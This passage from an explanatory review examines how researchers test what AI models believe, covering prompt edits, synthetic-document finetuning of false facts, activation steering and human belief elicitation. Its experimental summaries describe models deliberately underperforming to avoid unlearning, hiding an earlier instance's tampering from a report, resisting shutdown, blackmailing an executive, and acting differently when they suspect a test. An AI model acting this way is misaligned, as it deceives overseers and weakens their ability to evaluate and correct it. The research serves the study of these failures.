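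An edit can also leave the model's interpretation unchanged. DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading a document that said any model scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning" instead of being released. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, as if to protect itself, but its reasoning often showed confusion about whether the user wanted a low score. When Singh and colleagues added a sentence saying that the goal was to measure its maximum ability, R1 still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. In many transcripts, it acknowledged the sentence and then reasoned that it had to score low anyway to be released.

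More thorough rewriting lowered the rate to 4.2%, and the same changes lowered that of OpenAI's o3 from 31.6% to zero. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusion almost entirely explains the behaviour. But the edits did more than remove confusion. One deleted the remark that the test would decide whether the model could be released, and another moved the threat to a list of deleted passages. The edited text still implied that the threat applied, but a model that wanted to avoid unlearning might have taken it less seriously. The edits alone therefore don't establish that confusion was the cause, but the transcripts make it the better explanation.

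### Lying to stay consistent with an earlier self

R1 also provides the clearest example of an edit that revealed an unexpected cause. It had to answer mathematics questions and then report anything suspicious about them. In a note in R1's files, a supposed earlier instance of the model explained that it had replaced the original questions with easy ones so that nobody could assess the model for use in autonomous weapons. In 46.9% of runs, R1 then reported seeing nothing suspicious.

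Singh and colleagues had to check that R1 understood the question to cover the note before they could call this a lie. They changed the note so that the earlier instance had tampered with the questions for fun. This gave R1 little reason to hide anything, and it concealed the tampering in only one run of 86. The control tests R1's belief as well as its motive, because it shows that R1 generally knew the note was something to report.

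Opposition to weapons alone does not seem to explain R1's lying, which fell to 7.4% of runs when the note came from a human employee with the same objection. Changing the source had a much smaller effect on the other models, whose rates fell by half at most. R1 may have been more sensitive to the source because, when the note's author was also R1, it repeatedly reasoned that it ought to act consistently with what the same model had done.

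R1 expressed doubt about the employee's note in 16.6% of runs and about the note from itself in 12.2%. That difference is too small for greater trust in a note from itself to explain the sixfold drop in lying.

Singh and colleagues also intervened on the reasoning. They regenerated it from the first sentence about who wrote the note, rejecting every new sentence on that subject. Lying fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This supports the explanation, but the drop is only about a third as large as the one from changing the author. The note was still in the prompt, so it may have influenced R1 without any explicit sentence about who wrote it.

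A desire for consistency may not explain why R1 lied. The earlier instance had described how it answered the same feedback form, which gave R1 an example to copy. An employee could not have provided quite the same example. R1 lied much less when the note no longer ended with the hope that its reader would understand, and when the note told the reader to decide independently. The experiments show that R1's lying depended on who wrote the note and how, but not whether R1 valued consistency, followed a precedent or responded to a request.

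### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda had used the same approach on a better-known case in 2025. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models interfere with a command to shut down. Some readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examines a similar scenario, in which a model works through mathematics problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warns that the next request will shut down the model's machine. If the model allows the shutdown, it can't submit its answers.

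The investigators ran Gemini 2.5 Pro at least 1,000 times in each version and counted how often it immediately made the request.

| Version of the scenario | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions say to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| Same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
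| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

A model counted as non-compliant even if it only saved its work or looked around the file system before complying, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate does not mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

The last two rows distinguish the explanations best. If Gemini had a strong drive to survive, the threat of being wiped should have made it resist, and finishing its task should not have made it willing to shut down. It never resisted in 1,000 runs of each version, so its rate of resistance in each is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in at least 500 runs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models resisted because two of their instructions conflicted and it was unclear which took priority. They don't rule out a mild preference for survival, which a clear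 instruction could outweigh.

Other wordings were less effective. Palisade also told models that allowing shutdown should take priority over any other instruction, and OpenAI's reasoning models still often disobeyed. In Google DeepMind's version of the scenario, Palisade's prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models and describes the models as resisting to complete the task, which agrees with the Google DeepMind result. Surprisingly, the models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user. Ambiguity is only part of the explanation, since models may still disobey an instruction that is clear to a person.

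A critic who replied to the Google DeepMind post accepted the data but disputed the conclusion. Many goals give an agent a reason to stay switched on, because it can't achieve them once it is off. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence and have worried about it for years because it doesn't require any desire to survive. The critic argued that the models had followed this reasoning and that a clear instruction had merely outweighed it. Developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the investigators replied that the models were trying to finish a particular task, and that nothing in the results pointed to a general tendency to preserve themselves.

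The critic is right that adding an instruction shows what can override a motive, not that the motive was absent. But the version with the later shutdown removes the conflict without adding an instruction, and the resistance disappears there too. The best-supported explanation is that the models believed shutdown would prevent them from finishing and gave priority to finishing. Whether that is reassuring depends on how often future agents will have unfinished work when someone wants to stop them.

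### Automating the search

Singh and colleagues designed their edits by hand, which takes a lot of time for each case. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that automates the whole process.

CHIVE first runs a target model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots. Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of runs. It also writes a fixed yes-or-no question for counting that behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments, editing the prompt, collecting new responses and measuring the change in each one. Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

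In one example, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, made a mistake when explaining a program. The program contained a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns values from 2 to 11, although the names suggest a maximum of 10. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma put the top of the range at or near the number called "max". When CHIVE renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. Renaming only one input reduced the error nearly as much, but with the names "upper" and "lower" Gemma still made it 57% of the time. The two names together suggested a range, and Gemma gave that range in its summary even though its step-by-step working was correct.

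The agent's written explanations are less reliable than its measurements. It rejected the idea that Gemma had noticed the problem but avoided mentioning it, even though asking Gemma to look for bugs cut the error rate from 87% to 43%. Karvonen and colleagues score predictions only against the measured changes, not against the explanations.

They turn each experiment into a claim that a certain edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change is 50 points or more and false if it is 15 or less, and discard the cases in between. This wide gap makes mislabelling unlikely. With 30 runs of each version, an edit with no effect would appear to move a 50% rate by 50 points only about once in 10,000 tries. They also repeat each experiment and drop the roughly 10% of claims that fail to reproduce, along with those whose edits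 changed several things at once.

### Whether reading a model's activations helps

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test whether any of three tools that read a model's internal activations would help Claude Opus 4.8 predict which edits had changed Gemma's behaviour. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary prose. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many features, each with a short label.

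None of the three tools improved scores over the transcript alone. Opus scored 0.814 on the concordance index with only the transcript and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools, where guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of them. More tool calls, better prompts and a second target model did not change the result.

The tools usually detected both the feature that CHIVE had edited and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included the connection for three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Its descriptions were sometimes misleading. In one case, Gemma had to look up the goals of a streamer on Twitch, a video site, and chose the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool.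 The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

Earlier studies had found such tools useful, but they tested models that had been trained to hide a quirk. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, the word stands out in the activations because it appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, where anyone who reads the transcript can see it.

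Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why their test may understate what the tools can do. The behaviours were mostly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. More sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations. In practice, investigators also concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising, while the test averages over all cases. Finally, the tools matter most where no edit can check them, and the test can't include such cases because it needs edits to supply the right answers. These are good reasons to keep testing the tools, but they don't show that the tools work.

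### Training a model to predict the effect of edits

The results of these experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript and a proposed edit, asked whether the edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answer. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B.

Both models became much better at predicting the results of new experiments, including experiments on a different kind of transcript. They also improved on a task they were not trained on, which was to say whether an answer would change if a user's opinion or another hint were removed. But the larger model still tended not to report any influence. When the user's opinion had changed its judgement of a personal dispute, it reported this in 11% of cases, compared with 82% for the smaller model.

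This doesn't mean that the models learned to look inside themselves, because Opus 4.8 did about as well on new experiments after only reading the transcripts. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict each other, using the same data. Each model should have predicted itself better than the other could if it had private access to its own workings, but neither did. When models were trained to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

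### From a feature to a belief

Developers often use activation-reading tools to support claims about what a model believed. In a summary of their work, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". They point out that such a claim usually implies a counterfactual, and is reassuring only if the model would have respected its permissions had it thought the bypass illegitimate. Detecting the idea of legitimacy in the activations doesn't show this, particularly if the reading comes from after the action. They therefore recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment tests them.

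The counterfactual is a good test, but it can miss a belief that helped cause the choice. If Kimi believed both that the client was abusing people and that investors were being misled, either belief might have been enough for it to disclose. Removing only one would then leave the choice unchanged, even though both contributed to it.

Passing the test doesn't establish a belief either, because the edit shows that a feature affected the choice but not how. Gemma's error depended on the names "max" and "min", but those names may have made a familiar phrase about ranges more likely to come next without Gemma having any belief about them. When Kimi disclosed less often about a Swedish company, it may have believed that abuses were less likely there, or the word "Myanmar" may have made alarming language more likely.

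Singh and colleagues came closest to connecting a feature of the scenario with a belief when they added a statement that the company's conduct was lawful. They used another model to record what Kimi's reasoning said about the law. Before the edit, Kimi often presumed that the conduct was illegal and cited this as a reason to disclose it. Afterwards, Kimi usually called the conduct legal and sometimes cited that as a reason to stay silent. The edit changed a stated belief, and the action changed in the direction one would expect from the new belief. But the added text could also have affected the action directly, for example by making the company sound responsible. To separate these two effects, an experimenter has to change what the model believes without changing the text of the scenario.

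## Changing the belief and watching the behaviour

An experimenter can try to change what a model believes, without changing the task, by stating a claim in the prompt, training the model on documents that treat the claim as true, or editing the model's internal activations while it works. If the behaviour then changes as one would expect from the new belief, that is evidence that the belief causes the behaviour. But each method can also change the behaviour without changing the belief, or change much more than that belief.

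People who test agents for safety care particularly about whether an agent believes it is in a test. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If an agent behaves well only because of this belief, good test results are a poor guide to how it will behave in real use.

### Stating the claim in the prompt

The simplest method is to tell the model that something is true. But developers train models to follow their prompts, so a model may accept the claim as a premise, in Friedman and Duede's sense, without believing it. A model that does this will tend to say where the claim came from and give it up when challenged.

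Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, looked for both signs. They put false facts in a labelled part of the prompt for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test, the model's answers followed the false fact 30% of the time, but only 8% did so without citing the prompt. In another, after a user objected twice that reliable sources said otherwise, the model held on to the false fact in 0.6% of conversations.

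Sutradhar and Roger also examined the model's activations with the Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Applying the lens to an activation gives a ranked list of the words it makes more likely, including words the model never produces. They counted how many of the top ten were words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". Just after Qwen3-8B had read a false fact, the count averaged 0.53 across the middle layers of the network, compared with 0.007 for a true fact. The activations apparently represented the claim as false before the model began to answer.

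They then trained the model to treat such claims as its own knowledge. They used documents about many different false facts, and put the relevant fact before each document, in the labelled part of the prompt. They tested whether the model would use facts that were not in the training data without mentioning the prompt. It did so in 9% of answers to simple questions before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. In their main trained model, the count of falsity words also fell to about the level for true facts.

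This looks like belief, but the training may have made the model less critical of its prompt in general. When Sutradhar and Roger put false statements outside the labelled part, the count fell from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. Results for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, were also less convincing. After training, it followed the facts in about 90% of its answers, but at most 20% of its answers followed them without citing the prompt. A further stage of training rewarded models for using a fact without mentioning its source, and Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this could teach a model to hide the source without strengthening its belief in the fact.

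The same method can test the effect of believing that a situation is real. One scenario in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI email assistant will blackmail an executive after discovering that he is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Sutradhar and Roger's trained version of Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed him in 13 of 120 runs. When they added a statement that the mailbox was a live corporate account, the figure was 8, 13 or 20, depending on where in the prompt the statement appeared. Those differences could easily be chance. But the model had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs without the statement, so there was little suspicion for the statement to remove, and the result doesn't show that believing a scenario is real makes no difference.

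Stating a goal increased blackmail more when it was given as an instruction than when it was presented as a fact. With no stated goal, the model blackmailed in 11 of 60 runs. This rose to 23 of 60 when an instruction in the system prompt gave the model the primary goal of achieving practical results and not worrying about "theoretical ethical concerns", and to 14 when the labelled part of the prompt presented the same goal as a fact about the assistant. Prompt text can therefore change an agent's behaviour by instructing it, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence of a change in belief.

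### Training the model on documents that assume the claim

Synthetic document finetuning avoids giving the model anything that looks like an instruction. A researcher generates thousands of texts in which a false claim is simply part of the background, and trains the model on them in much the same way as it first learned about the world. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure:

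1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, including supporting background and likely consequences.
2. Have a language model propose types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then specific documents of each type.
3. Have it write the documents, criticise them and revise them.
4. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and train the model to predict the text.

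The web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. Slocum and colleagues usually implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One of the facts was that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

They call the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like ordinary knowledge its "belief depth". They tested, in part, whether the model used the fact in tasks that never mentioned it. The cake model had to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on baking temperature only through how quickly ovens wear out. Models with implanted facts used them in most of these tasks, and a model trained to believe in a different law of gravity even changed its estimate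 of the chance of finding planets around other stars. A persuasive system prompt worked about as well on these tasks. AlphaEdit, a method that overwrites individual facts in a model's weights, mostly failed.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models would hold on to a false fact under pressure. They told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked them to find the error in a passage that assumed the fact, and had another language model argue against it for four turns. Models given the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while models trained on documents usually defended it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Giving a trained model more time to reason made little difference. In one transcript, Qwen3-32B recalled that 350°F was the common advice, considered both temperatures, and settled on 450°F, the false figure.

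For the last part of the test, Slocum and colleagues trained probes on the model's activations for ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. The probes usually classified the implanted version as true and the real version as false. However, they did the same for facts that were only in the prompt, which the models often gave up when challenged. This supports Friedman and Duede's worry that probes cannot tell belief from acceptance. Using the Jacobian lens, by contrast, Sutradhar and Roger found signs that Qwen3-8B regarded prompted claims as false. It isn't clear that the two measures disagree, because the studies used different models and prompts. Slocum and colleagues chose the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts, while Sutradhar and Roger simply stated the fact.

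In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They then trained probes on the model's activations to separate truth from falsehood, using 59 of the 60 subjects each time and testing on the remaining one. If a probe classified an implanted falsehood as false, the activations for it still differed from those for true statements.

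### Which facts take hold

Success depended mainly on how plausible the fact was to begin with.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of training on documents |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Used and defended; the strict probes detected none |
| Conceivable event from before then | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Used and defended; the strict probes missed three of five |
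| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly used and defended, but the strict probes detected it |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Used in some tasks, but fragile when challenged and detected by the strict probes |

The training succeeded on the claims in the top row, but these were easy cases. Nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them, and the model often treated them as plausible even before the new training.

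A shallow belief can show up in some tasks and not in others. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but recognised the law as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. On Schwitzgebel's account of belief, the model is somewhere between believing the law and not believing it. An experimenter studying how such a belief affects a particular decision should therefore check that the model holds it in that setting.

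A probe may detect an implanted fact even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the strict probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement appeared. The model may have stored the fact along with some information about the odd documents it came from.

### What the training changes besides the belief

Training on documents gives a cleaner comparison than prompting does, because the original and trained models can receive exactly the same prompt. If the trained model sets the oven to 450°F in its code, the training caused the change, but it is less certain that a belief caused it. The description on which the documents were based includes consequences of the false fact, so some documents may have covered the same topics as the test questions. The model could then repeat what it read about bakeries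 without reasoning from a belief about cakes. The distant estimates make this less likely but don't rule it out.

Training a model on one false fact can also make it much more likely to accept others. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including some they had made up, such as a mineral called orrenite. The original Qwen3-8B gave the made-up things an average probability of 0.8% of being real. In 25 copies, each trained on documents about a single false fact, the average was 34%. The copies' confidence in real things was nearly unchanged.

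In the blackmail scenario, the original Qwen3.6-27B blackmailed the executive in 121 of 240 runs, and the version trained on false facts about other subjects did so in 33 of 240. An experimenter who compared the original with a model trained to believe "this is real" could mistake a side effect of training this large for an effect of the belief.

Training a model on documents that describe bad behaviour may change more than its factual beliefs. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model trained on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks. Even before any training that rewarded cheating, the Jacobian lens showed words like "fake", "secretly" and "trick" as the model began to answer ordinary coding requests. The lens showed almost no such words in a comparison model that had not been trained on the documents.

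The obvious control is to train another copy on the same number of documents about a different false fact. Sutradhar and Roger's lens measurements include such a comparison. Models trained on one false fact showed almost no sign of regarding it as false, but they still showed signs of regarding the facts implanted in other copies as false. The average count of these signs was 0.006 for a model's own fact and 0.32 for the others. The training therefore affected the chosen fact much more than other facts, although it made the models more credulous overall.

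### Steering, and a habit that appears only in tests

Steering changes a model's activations while leaving both the prompt and the weights alone. Suppose a researcher wants to change the belief "this is a test". She can record the activations at one layer while the model reads tasks presented as tests, do the same for those tasks presented as ordinary use, and subtract the averages:

v = mean activation (test) − mean activation (ordinary use).

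During a new task, she replaces each activation h with h + αv. A positive α should make the model more inclined to treat the task as a test, and a negative α less inclined. She can also remove the direction by replacing h with h − (h · u)u, where u is v scaled to length 1. She can turn the edit on and off or vary its strength, which is hard to do with training. But an edit may do very little, as in the attempts to redirect an agent's moves in the grid puzzle.

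The vector may contain more than a belief. If a model writes neater code in tests, the difference between the two averages will probably include something like "write neat code". Subtracting the vector would then make the code messier even if the model still thought it was being tested.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, designed an experiment to avoid this. They gave a model the harmless habit of writing type hints in Python code when it was being tested. Type hints are optional notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. They first trained the model on documents saying that it wrote type hints during evaluations but not in deployment, when real users rely on it, and that it recognised a particular cue as a sure sign of a test. They then trained it further to reinforce the use of type hints in evaluation settings.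 The resulting model wrote them more often in tests than in deployment.

Hua and colleagues built their steering vector from the original model, before it was trained to write type hints only in tests, so the vector could not encode that habit. Adding the vector to the trained model made it act as though it were deployed, even when the test cue was present. The best explanation is that the vector changed something about whether the model took itself to be in a test, and that the habit depended on this.

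The original model may already have associated tests with careful code, which includes type hints. Applying the vector to the original model would check this, because its use of type hints should not change if the vector affects only the sense of being tested. The method may also work less well on evaluation awareness that arises in ordinary training, where nobody has written documents telling the model how it behaves in tests.

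### Test awareness does not always make models safer

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed test awareness in three open models with about 32 billion parameters each. They began with pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether a website or organisation looked real or made up. A judge model marked the passages of reasoning in which the tested model suspected a test. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these from ordinary passages, then shifted 800 rows of the model's weights towards or away from the probe's direction. This method edits weights instead of activations, but for the same purpose.

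They measured the effect on 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging an academic transcript from Stanford University and forging one from "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the task.

| Model | Name used in the task | Unedited | Less test-aware | More test-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| QwQ | Made up | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
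| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 | Made up | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| Distill-Qwen | Made up | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

QwQ and Distill-Qwen complied more when the edit increased test awareness and less when the edit reduced it. This would make sense if they assumed that nobody would be harmed in a test. Qwen3 complied about twice as often when the edit reduced test awareness, and Abdelnabi and Salem conclude that suspicion of a test had reduced its compliance.

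The Qwen3 result is hard to interpret. If suspicion made the model refuse, increasing its suspicion should have made it refuse more often, but it complied slightly more. The edits that reduced awareness could also be up to five times as strong as those that increased it, so they may have weakened Qwen3's refusals in general. Random edits of the same size would help settle this, but the main results don't include any.

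The edits also changed two thoughts at once. A model that thinks "the user is checking whether I refuse" has a reason to refuse, while one that thinks "none of this is real" has a reason to comply. Abdelnabi and Salem trained the probe only on the suspicion of being tested, but when they increased test awareness in QwQ, the share of responses that voiced this suspicion rose from 17.7% to 57.9%, and the share that treated the request as hypothetical rose from 32.0% to 71.2%. The experiment therefore can't show which thought affected compliance. Models with different preferences may also act differently on the same belief, so opposite effects across models don't mean the belief is irrelevant.

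### Suppressing "fake" in the blackmail scenario

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic ran the blackmail scenario with the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the Jacobian lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests the model had detected that the situation was staged.

The researchers chose 28 words and word fragments associated with recognising a test, including "scenario", "benchmark" and "simulation", and removed the matching directions from the model's activations. They ran six versions of the blackmail scenario 30 times each, with and without this edit. The share of runs in which the model said in its reasoning that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3% with the edit. Blackmail rose from 0 of 180 runs to 13 of 180, or 7%. The 95% Wilson interval for the rate with the edit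 is about 4% to 12%, and the rate without it is probably below 2%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

In most of the edited runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that test awareness was only one of the causes of its good behaviour.

The fall from 71% to 3% is weak evidence that the belief changed. Each removed direction by construction makes the model more likely to say a particular word, so removing it should make that word rarer whatever the model believes. In another of their experiments, the model read a sentence that implied France without naming it, then was asked either to name that country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in either task. Removing it in earlier layers left the model able to name France, but it failed to avoid France about five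 times as often. The early edit removed information the model needed to avoid the word, while the late edit mainly affected what it said.

The rise in blackmail is better evidence, because the model can refuse without using any of the 28 words. But part of the effect may have come through the written reasoning. If an agent can't write "this is clearly a test", that sentence can't influence the rest of its reasoning, and the grid experiments showed that one sentence can matter a lot.

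### Sorting runs by what the model says

Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that blackmail was much more common when a model said the scenario was real than when it said it was a test. This shows that what the model says about its situation predicts what it does, but the researchers sorted the runs afterwards by what the model said and did not change the belief themselves.

Even when every run in such a comparison begins with the same text, differences in the sampled reasoning can make the groups differ. Caution early in a run may lead the model both to suspect a test and to decline to blackmail. In another run, a model already inclined towards blackmail may call the scenario real because that makes the threat seem worth sending. Gurnee and colleagues' edit is evidence that the belief causes part of the difference, at least in Sonnet 4.5, but most of the edited runs still ended without blackmail.

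Abdelnabi and Salem's results show that comparing a model's behaviour with and without a stated belief can mislead about the belief's effect. Before any editing, QwQ carried out 16.4% of the requests where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and 38.8% of those where it didn't. Abdelnabi and Salem suspect that the less harmful requests aroused less suspicion and were also easier to agree to. Editing QwQ to increase its test awareness made it forge more documents, although the lower compliance rate might suggest that suspicion made it safer. The two results aren't fully comparable, since the forgery tasks were a separate set and the edits had no clear effect on compliance with the original requests.

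### One belief or a general disposition

Directions in a model's activations can overlap, so removing one may weaken another. Suppose the direction for "this is a test" has a cosine of 0.5 with a direction for general caution, and an activation measures 4 along the test direction and 3 along the caution direction. Removing the test direction reduces the measurement along the caution direction to 3 − (4 × 0.5) = 1. The agent might then behave worse because it had become less cautious, even if its belief about being tested had no effect on its behaviour.

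The 28 directions in the blackmail experiment were probably not specific to tests. One of the fragments was "fals", and "fake" also appeared in other situations. The lens showed "fake" when Claude Opus 4.6 invented a software bug to report as a real discovery, and when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that someone had fabricated. Removing such directions could therefore weaken the model's general sense that something is false or dishonest, including its recognition that its own plan is dishonest.

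Several controls would help to distinguish a change in one belief from a broader change:

- Remove the same number of unrelated directions, with the same total effect on the size of the activations. In the France experiment, Gurnee and colleagues tried a different country's direction and found a smaller effect. For blackmail, they compared the edited model only with the unedited one.
- Apply the edit when the model already takes the situation to be real. There is then no belief in a test to remove, so any rise in blackmail must come from something else.
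- Measure behaviours that a loss of caution wouldn't explain. Type hints are useful here because a model has no ethical reason to write them. If one edit both stopped the type hints and increased blackmail, but changed neither when the model thought it was deployed, a changed belief about being tested would be the most natural explanation.
- Ask the edited model about consequences of the belief, such as whether a real person will read its email, along with unrelated factual questions. The answers about consequences should change and the others should stay the same.
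- Replace one idea with another instead of deleting it. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country's direction for another's, the model gave the answer for the new country in 42 of 48 cases. Mere damage would not produce correct answers about a different country. The same method never worked for relations between numbers at normal strength, so it may not work for every belief.

Even a well-controlled edit may act on something other than a belief. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work with a question. The model's behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the directions that the training had strengthened, for words such as "honest" and "integrity", undid most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the directions affected its conduct, but honesty is a value rather than a belief about the situation.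 Editing a value and editing a belief would look much the same, so the researcher has to compare how behaviour changes across different tasks to work out which was edited.

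## How well people report what they believe

Researchers can retrain a model on documents or delete a direction from its activations, but they can't do the same to a person, so research on human beliefs relies heavily on asking. People's statements seem a natural standard for judging a model's, but they are not always a good guide to what people do.

Suppose a woman who hates getting wet says there is a 70% chance of rain, then leaves her umbrella at home. She may not have meant what she said, or she may have forgotten it by the time she left. She may never have had a definite view, and would have said 40% if asked a minute later. Or she may have believed it, remembered it and still failed to act on it. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have each studied some of these possibilities. Whether she could explain why she left the umbrella behind is a separate question, which the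 psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made famous.

### Paying for an honest probability

Economists often pay people for accurate probabilities. *Belief Elicitation in the Lab* (Schotter and Trevino, 2013) traces the most common method, the quadratic scoring rule, to a 1950 proposal for giving weather forecasters a reason to be honest. *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs* (Nyarko and Schotter, 2002) used this rule to pay players for estimating how likely an opponent was to choose Red rather than Green. The payment was the Brier score described earlier, in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the report and what the opponent did, but the maximum was 10 cents instead of a dollar.

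The table shows what a player who believes that Red is 80% likely can expect from four different reports.

| Report | Payment if Red | Payment if Green | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 9.1 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

She maximizes her expected payment by reporting her real belief, whatever it is. If p is that belief and r is her report, her expected payment in cents is 10 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²]. Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when r = p. If her real belief were 80%, the absolute-distance scoring that Yamin and colleagues tried on models would give her an expected 8 cents for reporting 100% but only 6.8 cents for reporting 80%.

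The quadratic rule has two weaknesses. It barely penalizes small lies, since being 10 points off costs a tenth of a cent, and it assumes that she cares only about her average payment. A cautious person may prefer a report nearer 50%, which makes the two possible payments more equal. If she valued these payments by their square roots, for example, her best report would be about 74%.

A newer method, the binarised scoring rule, rewards people with chances of winning a fixed prize, so those who want the best chance of winning should report their beliefs honestly, however cautious they are about money. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested the method by telling students the probability that a red urn had been selected, such as 8 in 10, and asking them to report it. Students who saw how each answer changed their chances of winning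 $8 gave wrong answers 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for students who were told only that honesty gave them the best chance.

The extra errors mostly leaned towards 50%. When the true probability was not 50%, 28% of answers moved towards the middle if students saw the details, compared with 6% if they did not. A student who believes 80% and reports 70% lowers her overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises her chance in the less likely case from 36% to 51%. Some students knew the right number but had a reason to report another. One explained that reporting 50% secured a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was.

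This distortion can change a study's conclusion. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, which had found that men were more overconfident than women. The same gap appeared when they withheld the details of the incentives from participants, but not when they provided those details. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) conclude from a review that complex payment methods do not systematically work better than simply asking. The evidence is mixed, since Schotter and Trevino describe experiments in which payment made reported beliefs more accurate. Still, the review suggests that being unable to pay a language model for its honest probability is less of a problem than it might seem.

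### Choosing the best move, given one's own belief

A sincere probability is of limited use to an observer if the person doesn't act on it. Economists use games to test whether people act on the beliefs they state. Because they know the payoffs, they can work out a player's best response, which is the move with the highest expected payoff given her stated belief about the other player.

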